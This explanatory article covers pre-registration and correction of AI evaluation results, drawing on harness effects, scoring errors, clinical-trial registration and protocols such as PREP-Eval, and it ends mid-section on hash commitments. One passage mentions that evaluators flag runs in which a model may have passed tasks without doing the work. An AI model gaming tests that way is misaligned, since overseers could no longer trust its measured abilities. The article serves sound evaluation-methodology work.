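# Pre-registering AI evaluations and correcting their published results

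## Headline claims in AI evaluation and how they fail

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it behaves under set conditions. Developers evaluate their own models, and government institutes, universities, other companies and non-profit organisations also evaluate them. Most of these models are large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and produce text, including computer code and commands to other software. The result usually reaches the public as a one-sentence headline claim, such as "the model solved 62% of a set of programming tasks" or "model A outperforms model B".

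Headline claims are sometimes wrong, and AI researchers are still working out how to prevent and correct the errors. They can draw on older practices from medicine and psychology. One is pre-registration, in which researchers make a time-stamped, unalterable record of their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before they see any results. Another is the correction, a public notice that changes a published result and explains what was wrong with it.

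### From tasks to a sentence

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method for marking the answers. A task may be a multiple-choice question with a stored answer, or a broken program for the model to repair, with automatic tests to check the repair. The harness, which many researchers call a scaffold, is the software that sends each task to the model, gives the model any tools it may use and records what comes back. Evaluators often do not have the model on their own machines, so the harness reaches it through an endpoint, which is a network address labelled with the model's name. The name does not guarantee which model answers.

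Next, a program scores each answer by comparing it with a key or running tests, or a second language model grades it against a written rubric. The analysis combines the grades into one figure, often a plain average and sometimes the output of a statistical model, and then somebody writes the headline claim.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the many steps behind a result that most readers see only as a number of hours. METR, a non-profit evaluator, estimates how long a task a model can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. Its staff first choose and adjust a harness on a small development set. They then launch six independent runs on every task in a larger test set, about 1,000 runs in all, and often have to restart some because the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing. Automatic searches and human readers flag runs in which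 the model may have passed without doing the work, and several reviewers settle the final grades. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

### What the sentence leaves out

A score depends on the whole measurement setup, though the headline usually names only the model. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at Snorkel AI, listed the parts of that setup for Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*: the checkpoint (the saved version of the model), the configuration (including how much time and computing the model may use), the harness, and the grading. The research organisation Epoch AI found that prompt wording also matters, but according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, scores varied most when it changed the API provider, the company whose servers run the model.

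The choice of harness can even change which model scores higher. CORE-Bench is a benchmark that asks AI agents to reproduce the results of published scientific papers from the papers' code and data. In December 2025, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard team reported in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in the team's own harness and 78% in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for programming. The older Opus 4.1 did worse in Claude Code, scoring 42% compared with 51% in the team's harness, according to the leaderboard page *CORE-Bench Hard*. Either model could therefore be accurately reported as outperforming the other, depending on the harness used.

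A comparison can also mix harnesses without anyone noticing. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, a widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% on the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 against 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reported that the first score came from an OpenAI harness that preserves the model's reasoning between requests, and the second from the benchmark's standard harness, in which Astra scored 62.7%. When both models use the standard harness, Astra's lead falls from 92 percentage points to 55. TNW, a technology site, admitted that its own launch coverage had made the same mixed comparison.

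Headline claims can also omit how evaluators chose the score and how precise it is. OpenAI's launch post for Astra included a disclaimer that its scores were "the maximum at any effort", but a reader who sees only the score will not know this. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the accompanying technical document did not give the number of test items for one of OpenAI's internal benchmarks. Without that number, an outsider cannot estimate how much of a gap between scores is due to chance.

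### Five kinds of error

An omission does not by itself make a claim false. Five kinds of error can overturn one: testing the wrong model, faulty tasks or answer keys, faulty scoring, faulty analysis, and wording that goes beyond the data. How much work evaluators have to redo depends largely on the stage of the evaluation at which the error occurs.

A mistake about which model was tested is hard to spot because the rest of the report can be correct. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) examined whether language models rate an argument differently depending on who supposedly makes it. Earlier versions of the paper listed Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the tested models, but a check of the raw logs found that Claude Sonnet 4 had answered in every Claude run. Previous checks had compared the paper with the project's lab book and other derived documents, which could not establish that it matched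 the logs. Because a single model had answered throughout those runs, relabeling them could fix the error. When two models have produced the answers, someone has to sort the answers by model before relabeling them.

Tasks can also be faulty. The CORE-Bench team validated each paper by hand before including it, but one task later became impossible because the paper's code downloads a dataset from an address that no longer works. Other tasks were specified so loosely that the graders marked valid interpretations as failures. Evaluators can drop or rewrite such tasks and recalculate the scores, provided they do so for every model in the comparison.

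Faulty scoring marks correct answers wrong or wrong answers correct. The CORE-Bench team ran each task three times by hand and accepted any answer inside a 95% prediction interval around its own results, to allow for rounding and noise. When the three runs gave exactly the same number, the interval had no width, so the grader rejected correct answers over tiny differences in floating-point arithmetic. Regrading by hand and removing the impossible task raised the score of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 78% to 95%. Such errors had mattered little when the best agents solved about 20% of the benchmark, but they became apparent when a strong agent got most of the other tasks right. The leaderboard now gives both figures for that entry but has no hand-checked figures for the others, so the 95% is not comparable with the scores below it.

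Analysis can fail even when every grade is correct. METR fits a curve for each model on which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a task takes a human, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time (its "50% time horizon"), β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Until 3 March 2026, the fitting procedure also penalised large values of β, which made every curve slightly too shallow. For strong models, a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. This error is easy to correct because the runs and grades don't need to change.

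A headline can misstate a correct result. METR's time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not the time an agent spends on them. The tasks are self-contained problems, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with success criteria that a computer can check. Most jobs are messier. METR therefore rejects the claims that an eight-hour time horizon means a machine can work alone for a day or take over an eight-hour job. Correcting such a claim requires changing only the wording, but the claim is hard to retract once it has spread.

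### An invented example: models A and B

Suppose evaluators give 1,000 tasks to two models. Model A solves 620 and model B solves 550, so the evaluators publish the claim that A outperforms B by 7 percentage points. Someone then reads the logs and finds that on 200 of the tasks, a safety filter blocked model A and the service passed the request to another model without indicating this in the answer. Such a substitute answer is called a fallback, and DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes a real case. The fallback model solved 140 of those 200 tasks.

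| Tasks | Solved under A's name | Solved by B | Gap (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 620 (62.0%) | 550 (55.0%) | 7.0 | 2.2 |
| 200 that the fallback model answered | 140 (70.0%) | 90 (45.0%) | 25.0 | 4.8 |
| 800 that model A answered | 480 (60.0%) | 460 (57.5%) | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The standard error describes how far the gap would typically move if the evaluators repeated the test with a fresh set of similar tasks. For two success rates p_A and p_B on n tasks each, treated as independent, it is

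SE = √( p_A(1 − p_A)/n + p_B(1 − p_B)/n )

On all 1,000 tasks, the standard error is √(0.62 × 0.38/1,000 + 0.55 × 0.45/1,000) = 0.022, or 2.2 points. The 7-point gap is more than three times as large, and its 95% confidence interval (the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) runs from 2.7 to 11.3 points. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large. On the 800 tasks that model A actually answered, the standard error is √(0.60 × 0.40/800 + 0.575 × 0.425/800) = 0.0246, or about 2.5 points. The gap on these tasks is also 2.5 points, and its interval runs from 2.3 points in B's favour to 7.3 points in A's, so the difference is within noise.

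A seemed to lead by 70 tasks, but 50 of those came from the fifth of the test that the fallback model answered. The results therefore no longer support the claim that A outperforms B, but they do not disprove it, because the new interval includes both a tie and the original 7-point lead. The remaining 800 tasks are also not a random sample of the 1,000. Model B solved 57.5% of them but only 45% of the tasks on which the filter stopped A, so the new comparison uses an easier set, at least for B.

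A paired analysis could change the verdict. Both models attempted the same tasks, so an evaluator who has the task-by-task results can count only the tasks that one model solved and the other did not. If A and B disagreed on no more than about 100 of the 800 tasks, a net lead of 20 would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Published totals are not enough for this calculation.

### Who relies on the claim, and what official guidance asks for

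An error of this size matters because people act on the claim. Developers weigh evaluation results when they decide whether to release a model, and regulators use them to judge whether that decision was sound. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires that model evaluations demonstrate internal validity, external validity (whether results hold outside the test) and reproducibility. Buyers rely on scores too. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced draft guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, in January 2026, lists procurement specialists and business decision-makers among the readers of evaluation reports. Forlini notes that a high rank also helps a company win customers and sometimes hire engineers, so developers have a commercial interest in ranking well.

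Other researchers also depend on published scores to check their own tests. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union, has issued guidance for outside evaluators called *Best Practice*. It warns that a provider may serve a model in a degraded state, for example through a faulty configuration. To catch this, it recommends that evaluators compare their first results with scores published by the developer or others, and look into large discrepancies. The advice is sensible, but a wrong published score can then make a sound new test seem faulty.

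*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's federal industry department (ISED), gives the fullest official list of what evaluators should report. ISED says they should state at least the evaluation's intent and the context of use it is meant to inform, the method, the model's version and settings, the result's limits and statistical uncertainty, and any conflict of interest. It wants confidence intervals in almost all evaluations. In its example, one model scores 83 out of 100 and another 87, but the intervals overlap, so there may be no statistical reason to think the second model is better. ISED also says evaluators should withhold some material, such as datasets with dangerous content, methods for defeating a model's safeguards, and test questions that could leak into the training of later models.

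Following ISED's list would not have prevented the error in the comparison of models A and B. The evaluators could have stated their purpose, named A's version and settings in good faith, and reported an interval of 2.7 to 11.3 points around the wrong gap. The network's guidance comes closer. It tells evaluators to keep full logs of inputs and outputs and to record the model version, provider, exact code version and all relevant settings, and it calls pre-registration best practice. But logs help only if somebody checks them for the right thing, and in the example that happened after publication. ISED's list has no item for errors found that late. Chen, speaking to Forlini about the Astra launch, proposed an industry norm that would cover part of this problem by having companies that revise a benchmark figure report what has changed about the assessment.

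## Pre-registration and what it achieved in medicine and psychology

The confidence interval around the gap between models A and B is valid only if the evaluators planned that single comparison, and how to make it, before they saw any scores. If they tried several prompts or scoring rules and published the version with the widest gap, the usual formula understates the risk of error. A reader of the report cannot tell which happened unless the evaluators left a record of their plan.

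### Pre-registration and its relatives

Pre-registration supplies that record. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) specifies that the record belongs in a public repository run by a third party. An analysis that follows the recorded plan is confirmatory, and its stated error rates hold. An analysis that researchers choose after seeing the results is exploratory. Its finding may well be right, but the data that suggested the finding are not an independent test of it. Any departure from the plan is a deviation. Researchers often have good reasons to deviate, and a deviation misleads readers only if researchers don't disclose it.

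Medicine has a narrower form of pre-registration, which doesn't require a plan for the statistical analysis. Before a clinical trial starts, investigators enter its design and outcomes in a public registry, such as the American ClinicalTrials.gov. They name a primary outcome, which they will use to judge the treatment, and usually several secondary ones.

For a registered report, a journal sends the plan to reviewers before the researchers collect data and, if the reviewers approve it, agrees in principle to publish the results whatever they are. Ordinary pre-registration commits only the researchers, so a journal can still reject a study because it found no effect.

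Machine-learning researchers use a different safeguard, the held-out test set, which consists of tasks that developers keep out of a model's training. It guards against memorised answers, but an evaluator can still score the same tasks in ten ways and report only one of the results.

Physicists sometimes use blind analysis, in which they hide the result from themselves, for instance by having software add a secret number to the quantity they are measuring. They can then look for faults in real data and adjust their methods, and they remove the secret number only after they have finalized the analysis. This is more flexible than planning the analysis without any data, but outsiders have to trust that nobody looked at the result early.

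### The arithmetic of choosing afterwards

A statistical test at the 5% level gives a false positive one time in twenty when there is no real effect. With k independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is

P = 1 − 0.95^k

For ten tests this is 1 − 0.599, or about 40%. Researchers can compensate with a stricter threshold. Ten tests at the 0.5% level, for example, have a combined false-positive rate of about 5%. But this requires an honest count of the tests, which readers can rarely get from the final report.

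Picking the best of several scores also inflates the score itself. Suppose k versions of a model are equally good, and each measured score is the true value plus normally distributed noise with standard error s. On average, the best score exceeds the truth by

E = s × ∫ x · k · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(k−1) dx

Here φ is the bell curve of the standard normal distribution, and Φ(x) is the chance that a draw from it falls below x. The formula weights each value x by the likelihood that one of the k draws lands there and the others fall below it. For ten versions (k = 10), the integral is 1.54.

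| Tests or versions tried | Chance of at least one false positive | Average excess of the best score (standard errors) | Excess if the standard error is 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 23% | 1.16 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 40% | 1.54 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 64% | 1.87 | 3.7 |

If a benchmark has a standard error of 2 points and a model's true score is 60%, a developer who tries ten equally good prompts and reports the best score will report about 63% on average. If the developer tests an equally good rival model only once, it will find a "statistically significant" lead for its own model about 14% of the time, compared with 2.5% if it had tried one prompt on each model.

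These numbers assume that the ten scores vary independently. When ten prompts run on the same tasks, chance affects their scores in partly the same way, and if the scores have a correlation of 0.5, the excess falls from 3.1 to 2.2 points. Versions can also differ in real ability, and then part of the gain from picking the best one is real. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra gives each score as the maximum at any effort setting. These scores may include both kinds of gain, and readers can't tell from the maximum alone how much of each. Running the winning version again on fresh tasks would remove the excess due to luck.

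### Heart trials before and after registration

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, compared trials whose investigators were free to choose an outcome afterwards with trials registered in advance. They examined all 55 large heart-disease trials of drugs and dietary supplements that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute had funded between 1970 and 2012. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none had been registered in advance, and 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome. The 25 published in 2000 or later had all been registered in advance, and 2 (8%) showed a significant benefit.

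Because registration began for every trial at once, anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the drop. Kaplan and Irvin found little support for some of these other explanations. Investigators had compared the treatment with a placebo about equally often in both periods (60% and 64%), so tougher comparisons were not the cause. But ordinary heart care had improved, which leaves a new treatment less room to help, and the institute had become much more involved in running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin say their design does not allow a causal conclusion.

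The choice of outcome is another possible confounder. In their list of trials, 10 of the 17 early successes were on measurements such as blood pressure, weight or the narrowing of an artery, which are easier to change than the death rate. By a rough count, trials whose primary outcome was death or a clinical event, such as a stroke, succeeded 7 times out of 14 before 2000 and once out of 21 afterwards. The choice of outcome therefore accounts for many of the early successes but little of the decline.

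The most persuasive evidence comes from the later group alone, so it does not depend on comparing two eras. Twelve of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular outcome other than the primary one. If their investigators had been free to present that outcome as primary, the later success rate might have looked much like the earlier one. This shows that switching outcomes could have produced more positive results, but not that earlier investigators did it.

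The evidence from cancer research is less encouraging. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that registered trials of new cancer drugs favoured the test drug as often as unregistered ones, even after adjustment for sample size, blinding and industry sponsorship. The paper suggests that companies may have registered their most promising trials early. This could hide a real benefit of registration, but the result is still evidence that a registry entry alone is not enough to change what gets published.

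### Switched outcomes

A registry entry restrains researchers only if somebody compares it with the published report. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, did so for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015. For each trial, they found the outcomes that the investigators had specified before it began, searched the report for each one, and noted any new outcomes. If the investigators had declared a change, the team counted it as correct reporting.

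Even by this lenient standard, 58 trials (87%) had discrepancies. The investigators correctly reported 76% of their primary outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes without saying they were new, an average of more than five per trial.

A single missing secondary outcome was enough to put a trial in the 87%, and the team did not judge whether a switch changed the trial's conclusion. Thirteen trials (19%) had a more serious failure, leaving out a primary outcome altogether. The sample was small, and for 38 trials the team found no public protocol from before the start. The project had no comparison group of unregistered trials, so it cannot show whether registration had reduced switching. Goldacre and colleagues cite a systematic review in which eight studies examined the direction of the bias. In those studies, switching favoured statistically significant results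 in half the trials.

### Registered reports in psychology

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports in psychology with the first in each of 152 randomly sampled ordinary papers. The results supported the hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

The 96% is suspicious even without the comparison. Let π be the share of tested hypotheses that are true, and let P be the statistical power, meaning the chance that a study detects an effect that exists. With tests at the 5% level, the expected share of positive results is

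πP + 0.05(1 − π)

Even if every hypothesis is true, the share of positive results cannot exceed the studies' power, P. Without selection, a rate of 96% would therefore require power of at least 96% and hypotheses that were almost all true. But psychology studies have been notorious for low power, as Scheel points out in *Positive result rates in psychology*. By contrast, studies with 90% power would produce a rate of 44% if slightly under half of their hypotheses were true.

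The gap between 96% and 44% is too large to be chance, but the format may not explain all of it. Researchers choose whether to submit a registered report, and psychologists have often used the format to repeat findings they doubted. The format also combines a fixed plan with early peer review and a promise to publish. The promise alone could produce much of the gap, because it brings out null results that would otherwise go unpublished. Scheel and colleagues call reduced bias a plausible factor but do not claim to have isolated its effect.

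*Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a comparison in which 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports against 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They judged the registered reports more rigorous and found no difference in novelty or creativity. This makes it less likely that the explanation is that registered reports are weaker or duller studies.

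Replication attempts also suggest that the ordinary literature is too positive. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) retested 274 positive claims from papers published between 2009 and 2018. It found a significant result in the original direction for 151 of them (55%), although the new studies had ample power to detect effects of the original size.

### A paper on rigour and its missing plan

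If pre-registration and related practices work, findings that come from them should replicate more often. *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable*, published by John Protzko and colleagues in *Nature Human Behaviour* in November 2023, appeared to provide evidence of this. Four laboratories each contributed four new effects, ran a large confirmatory test of each, and then repeated their own and one another's experiments. Of 64 replications, 55 (86%) gave a significant result in the expected direction. Protzko and colleagues credited confirmatory tests, large samples, pre-registration and openness about methods. The Center for Open Science, a non-profit whose executive director, Brian Nosek, was a co-author, announced the paper under the title *the reforms are working*.

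The paper stated that every analysis was pre-registered, including those of the project as a whole. Two critics, Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer, checked the plan and found nothing about the comparison on which the paper's title was based. A computer scientist who blogs as Jessica then searched the project's files. Her post *of course its preregistered just give me a sec* (2023) describes a 2018 plan for an analysis that ended up in the paper's appendix, and a 2019 document listing exploratory analyses that did not appear in the paper. According to Bak-Coleman and Devezer's *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, the laboratories had set out to study the "decline effect", the idea that effects shrink as scientists keep investigating them, and replicability was not the project's original outcome.

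The missing plan mattered because "replicated" can reasonably be defined in several ways. Three of the 16 effects had failed their own confirmatory test, but 8 of their 12 replications were significant and counted as successes. Leaving those three effects out gives 47 successes in 52 replications, or 90%. Counting a replication as a success only if it agreed with its effect's confirmatory test, whether or not that test was significant, gives 51 in 64, or 80%. These rates are all high, so the choice of definition does not overturn the finding. But readers who believed the statement about pre-registration had no reason to ask about other definitions.

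Bak-Coleman and Devezer also raised a second objection, which no pre-registered plan could have resolved. In a passage quoted in *More on possibly rigor-enhancing practices in quantitative psychology research* (2023), they argue that the study was observational and could not support its main causal claim. Every laboratory used the rigorous practices, so there was no comparison group without them.

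The journal retracted the paper in September 2024 after investigating for more than seven months. In *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, Jessica (2024), a reviewer in the investigation, quotes the editors' reasons. They included the lack of pre-registration for the central analyses, despite statements to the contrary, and the selection of measures "with knowledge of the data". Jessica also found only a handful of the plans the authors said they had registered for their pilot studies, and thought retraction was clearly right.

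In a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *Highs and lows on the road out of the replication crisis* (2024), Nosek said the laboratories had pre-registered all the individual experiments and the tests for declining effects, but not the measures of replicability. The false statement was not in the first manuscript but appeared in a revision. Nosek could not say how it got there, and called his own failure to notice it the most embarrassing part. He denied that the team had changed its purpose after seeing the results, arguing that high replicability is what one would expect if effects do not decline. The team had always meant to report replication rates, he said, but had not realised how many ways there were to calculate them. He thought they should have labelled that analysis exploratory and reported every version.

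Outsiders were able to use the dated files to establish what the team had and had not planned, which would have been much harder if the laboratories had kept no public record. However, the files cannot settle the dispute about intentions.

### What a plan leaves undone

Pre-registration cannot rescue a bad theory or a poor measurement, as its critics often point out. A commenter on Jessica's account of the retraction argues that it still helps indirectly, because it makes apparently strong results harder to get from bad science and so reduces the motive for sloppy studies. Jessica is harsher, arguing that reformers can do harm when they present a few simple rituals as a route to solid science. The Protzko case gives her view some support, because a false statement about pre-registration got through peer review at a leading journal. It also gives readers a reason to open a study's plan before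 giving the study credit for having one.

Vague plans are a more practical problem. A plan that leaves four yes-or-no choices open allows 16 different analyses, and 16 independent tests would have a 56% chance of at least one false positive. Analyses of the same data overlap, so the real chance would be lower, but it could still be well above 5%. Nosek's team had this problem even with measures it had always intended to report. It had planned to use the criteria of an earlier replication project, but found too late that they did not specify how to count. A plan for an AI evaluation would need to specify prompts, retries and scoring in detail. A useful test is whether a stranger with the plan and the raw data would get the same number.

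The evidence is strongest for the complaint that deviations go unchecked. Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials with discrepancies, and the journals published 23 of them. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter, although both were listed as endorsing the reporting guidelines that the trials had breached. Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* suggested that switching outcomes was acceptable if it didn't affect the main results. Checking the trials was feasible. Each took the team one to seven hours, and the team later learned that two of the 756 discrepancies it had recorded were mistakes.

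## Pre-registering an evaluation of an AI model

A plan to "give 1,000 tasks to models A and B and compare their scores" is too vague for a stranger to get the same number from the raw data. It doesn't specify how many times each model may try a task, which harness sends the tasks, or what happens when a model refuses to answer.

### What the plan has to fix

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists these choices and includes a registration template. Vaccaro wrote the template for behavioural experiments in which language models replace human participants, for instance in economic games, but most of it applies equally to tests of ability. The table below adapts it to the comparison of models A and B.

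| What to fix | How precisely | Possible entry for models A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, provider and dates of access | Full version names; all queries within one named week |
| Settings | Temperature (the randomness in the model's choice of words), reasoning effort, limits on length, time and tool use | The same limits for both models |
| Prompts | Full text, including standing instructions and worked examples | One prompt, word for word |
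| Harness | Software version, tools, memory | One named release for both models |
| Tasks | Dataset version and exact items | 1,000 listed tasks |
| Attempts | Runs per task and how to combine them | One run; one retry after a network error |
| Scoring | Answer key or tests; for a grading model, its version and prompt | Automatic tests |
| Failed or refused answers | Count as wrong, exclude or retry | A refusal counts as unsolved |
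| Exclusions | When to drop a task or a whole run | Drop a task for both models if its tests reject a correct solution |
| Primary outcome | One number, one analysis and the result that would support the claim | Gap in tasks solved; A outperforms B if the 95% interval lies above zero |
| History | Prompts, models and settings already tried | 15 prompts, tried on 50 other tasks |

A pre-registration should specify the exact model version because a provider can change a model without changing its name. Vaccaro recommends writing "gpt-4-0125-preview" rather than "GPT-4" and including the date of access. This entry records only which model the evaluators meant to test, so they still have to check which one produced the responses.

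The rule for refused answers can reverse a result. In the invented comparison, a safety filter blocked model A on 200 of the 1,000 tasks. If the evaluators count those tasks as failures, A solves 480 and B solves 550, so B leads by 7 points. If they drop the 200 tasks for both models, A leads by 2.5 points. If they credit A with the fallback model's answers, A leads by 7 points. There are reasonable arguments for at least the first two rules, so an evaluator who picks the rule after seeing the totals can decide which model wins.

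Vaccaro uses an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of a number mentioned earlier to pull later estimates towards it, to show how far such choices can move a result. The experiment tested every combination of nine models, three standing instructions, three sizes of anchor, three ways of presenting it, five questions and two rules for outliers, 2,430 in all. On an index where people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6, the results ranged from below zero (estimates moved away from the anchor) to above 1. A researcher could have drawn on real runs to report either human-like anchoring "across three models" or no anchoring. Some of this spread may reflect true differences between models and questions, and Vaccaro presents the exercise as an illustration, not a study of anchoring.

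Vaccaro argues that ordinary benchmarks leave evaluators fewer choices because their tasks and metrics are standardised. This is fair for multiple-choice questions but less true of agents, which are models that use tools over many steps. The CORE-Bench team found that changing the harness reversed the order of two Claude models. Plans for agent evaluations need the most detail, but NAAIMES (2026), the guidance in which the international measurement network calls pre-registration best practice, excludes these evaluations because they raise extra questions about the harness and the sandbox, the closed-off computer environment where the agent works.

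### PREP-Eval's six phases

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, hosted pre-registration workshops in 2020 and 2021, for which researchers submitted experimental plans for review before they had results. In 2023, Jake Hofman and colleagues proposed a short registration template for predictive models and tried it with machine-learning researchers. Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, made registration part of a procedure for a whole evaluation. They think the procedure will help small and medium-sized teams most, since these often have no established way of working.

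The website *PREP-Eval v1.0* divides an evaluation into six phases. In the first, evaluators state the purpose, the system they will test, and what would count as success, including how much uncertainty they can accept. In the second, they choose and justify a method and specify the analysis. In the third, they write a project plan with a timeline and resources, circulate it for comment and, at step 3.2, submit everything so far to a time-stamped repository. In the fourth, they run pilot tests, carry out the full run and clean the data. In the fifth, they explore the data, do the planned analysis and check its assumptions. In the sixth, they draw conclusions, review how the project went and decide what to do next. At step 6.4, they complete the registration with a final report that documents and explains every deviation from the plan.

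Carro and colleagues describe the plan as "not carved in stone", and evaluators may return to an earlier phase when something goes wrong. This is realistic, since pilot tests often expose broken tasks. But the protocol also lets evaluators adjust the analysis plan at step 5.1, after a first look at the data. If they change an analysis at that point, it is exploratory, however well they document it, and they should label it as exploratory in the final report.

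Vaccaro is stricter about pilots and asks researchers to disclose any they ran before registering. If pilot results will shape later stages, researchers should also register the rules for this, such as switching to harder items from a backup set if accuracy exceeds 90%. Vaccaro accepts other deviations when researchers disclose and justify them. Evaluators who use PREP-Eval could meet the stricter standard by moving its pilots ahead of step 3.2 and reporting them there. For any later deviation, a useful entry would give the old rule, the new rule, the date, whether anyone had seen scores by then and, where possible, the result under both rules.

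### Secret runs and the next model

An evaluator can find out how a released AI model performs before registering the evaluation, because anyone can query the model, often for a few dollars. The evaluator can run the test in private, pick the version that gives the best result, register that version and run it again, and the public record will show nothing wrong. Investigators who register a drug trial in advance can't know the result, because they haven't treated the patients yet. Vaccaro's template requires researchers to declare what they have already tried and to attest that data collection has not begun. This makes cheating riskier, but researchers can still lie.

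*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers who use a language model as an instrument, for instance to sort thousands of texts, test on a model they cannot yet query. This is meant to reduce p-hacking, which is trying different analyses until one gives the desired, statistically significant result. The researcher settles the procedure on existing models, registers it with a rule for which future models are eligible, and runs the confirmatory analysis on the first eligible model released. The rule must be precise enough for an outsider to apply to any new release. It can name model families and set a maximum price, a minimum benchmark score or a limit on unusable answers.

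Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. In one, models classified 100 peer reviews from 2020 as human-written or AI-generated. The reviews predate public chatbots, so the true share of AI-generated reviews is taken to be 0%, and the researchers counted a false effect whenever a model labelled at least 3% as AI-generated. In the other task, models read food diaries for 100 pairs of consecutive days and judged on which day the person ate fewer calories. The correct answer is the second day about half the time, and the researchers counted a false effect whenever a model chose the second day at least 53% of the time.

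They ran 11 configurations, which differed in prompt wording, worked examples, randomness settings and whether the model saw one item or ten at a time, on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Let H(m, c) be 1 if configuration c produces a false effect on model m and 0 if it does not, and let next(m, c) be the next released model that gives usable answers with that configuration. Then

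mitigation rate = #{(m, c): H(m, c) = 1 and H(next(m, c), c) = 0} / #{(m, c): H(m, c) = 1 and next(m, c) exists}

The denominator is the number of false effects that a researcher could have found and registered, and the numerator is the number of those that the next model would have exposed.

| Task | Usable model–configuration pairs | False effects | Gone on the next model | Mitigation rate (95% interval) |
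|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 197 | 23 (12%) | 17 | 73.9% (53.5–87.5%) |
| Food diaries | 184 | 44 (24%) | 32 | 72.7% (58.2–83.7%) |

In the food task, 27% of the false effects survived on the next model, compared with a background rate of 24%, the share of all usable pairs that gave a false effect. The number of usable pairs comes from adding up the published results. Searching the old model for a flattering configuration therefore gave almost no advantage on the new one, which is the protocol's purpose. In the review task, 26% survived, compared with a background rate of 12%, so the search still gave some advantage. Four of the six surviving false effects came from prompts that presented ten reviews at once, a format that caused errors in three successive models from Google and Anthropic.

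The false effects were mostly small. A conventional test at the 5% level would require a rate of 59% in the food task, and only two of the 184 pairs reached it. The researchers chose the lower threshold to detect small shifts with 100 items, so the experiment provides little evidence about large, clearly significant false findings.

Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol. They registered on March 25, 2026, and the first eligible model, xAI's Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Seven configurations had produced false effects on GPT-5.4, the model released just before the registration, and six of them produced none on Grok 4.20. With only seven cases, the 95% interval for that proportion runs from about 49% to 97%. The researchers disclose in a footnote that GPT-5.4 was missing from the registration's list of pilot models. Using GPT-5.3 Chat, the last model on that list, would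 have given a more favorable result of five out of five.

The protocol worked fairly well even against researchers who try to get around it. When they registered whichever configuration had worked best or most often so far, the mitigation rate stayed at 60% or more. The rate was at least 50% when all eligible models came from one provider, though those samples were small. Real effects, created by resampling the food diaries, showed up on the next model about as often as in a repeat test on the same model. The median wait for a new model was about 10 days.

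### Claims about one named model

A sociologist who needs texts sorted can use any competent model, and so loses little by waiting for the next one. But the protocol does not work for testing the claim that model A outperforms model B. If evaluators register that comparison and then test A's successor, they learn how the successor performs, which neither confirms nor refutes the claim about A.

Evaluators can still register before A comes out, for instance by naming a developer's next flagship model as one side of the comparison, so that the claim is about that model itself. This works only for a model's first evaluations, and only if the evaluators have no early access. Grok 4.20 was almost certainly running inside xAI when Thomas and colleagues registered, so the protocol would not have restrained xAI's own staff.

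When a model is already on the market, evaluators can still pre-register an evaluation by using new tasks. They register their plan first, then write the tasks or obtain them from someone who has kept them sealed. Even if they have queried the model many times, they haven't seen its results on these tasks. They may still have learned which kinds of task it does well on, so the plan should also specify how the task writers will choose their material.

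### Hashes as commitments

Sealed tasks create a practical problem. Evaluators who publish them in a registration let developers train on them, and evaluators who keep them back give readers no way to know that the tasks stayed the same. A cryptographic hash solves this. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, and changing a single comma produces a completely different string. Before the test, the evaluators publish

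c = SHA-256(r ‖ plan)

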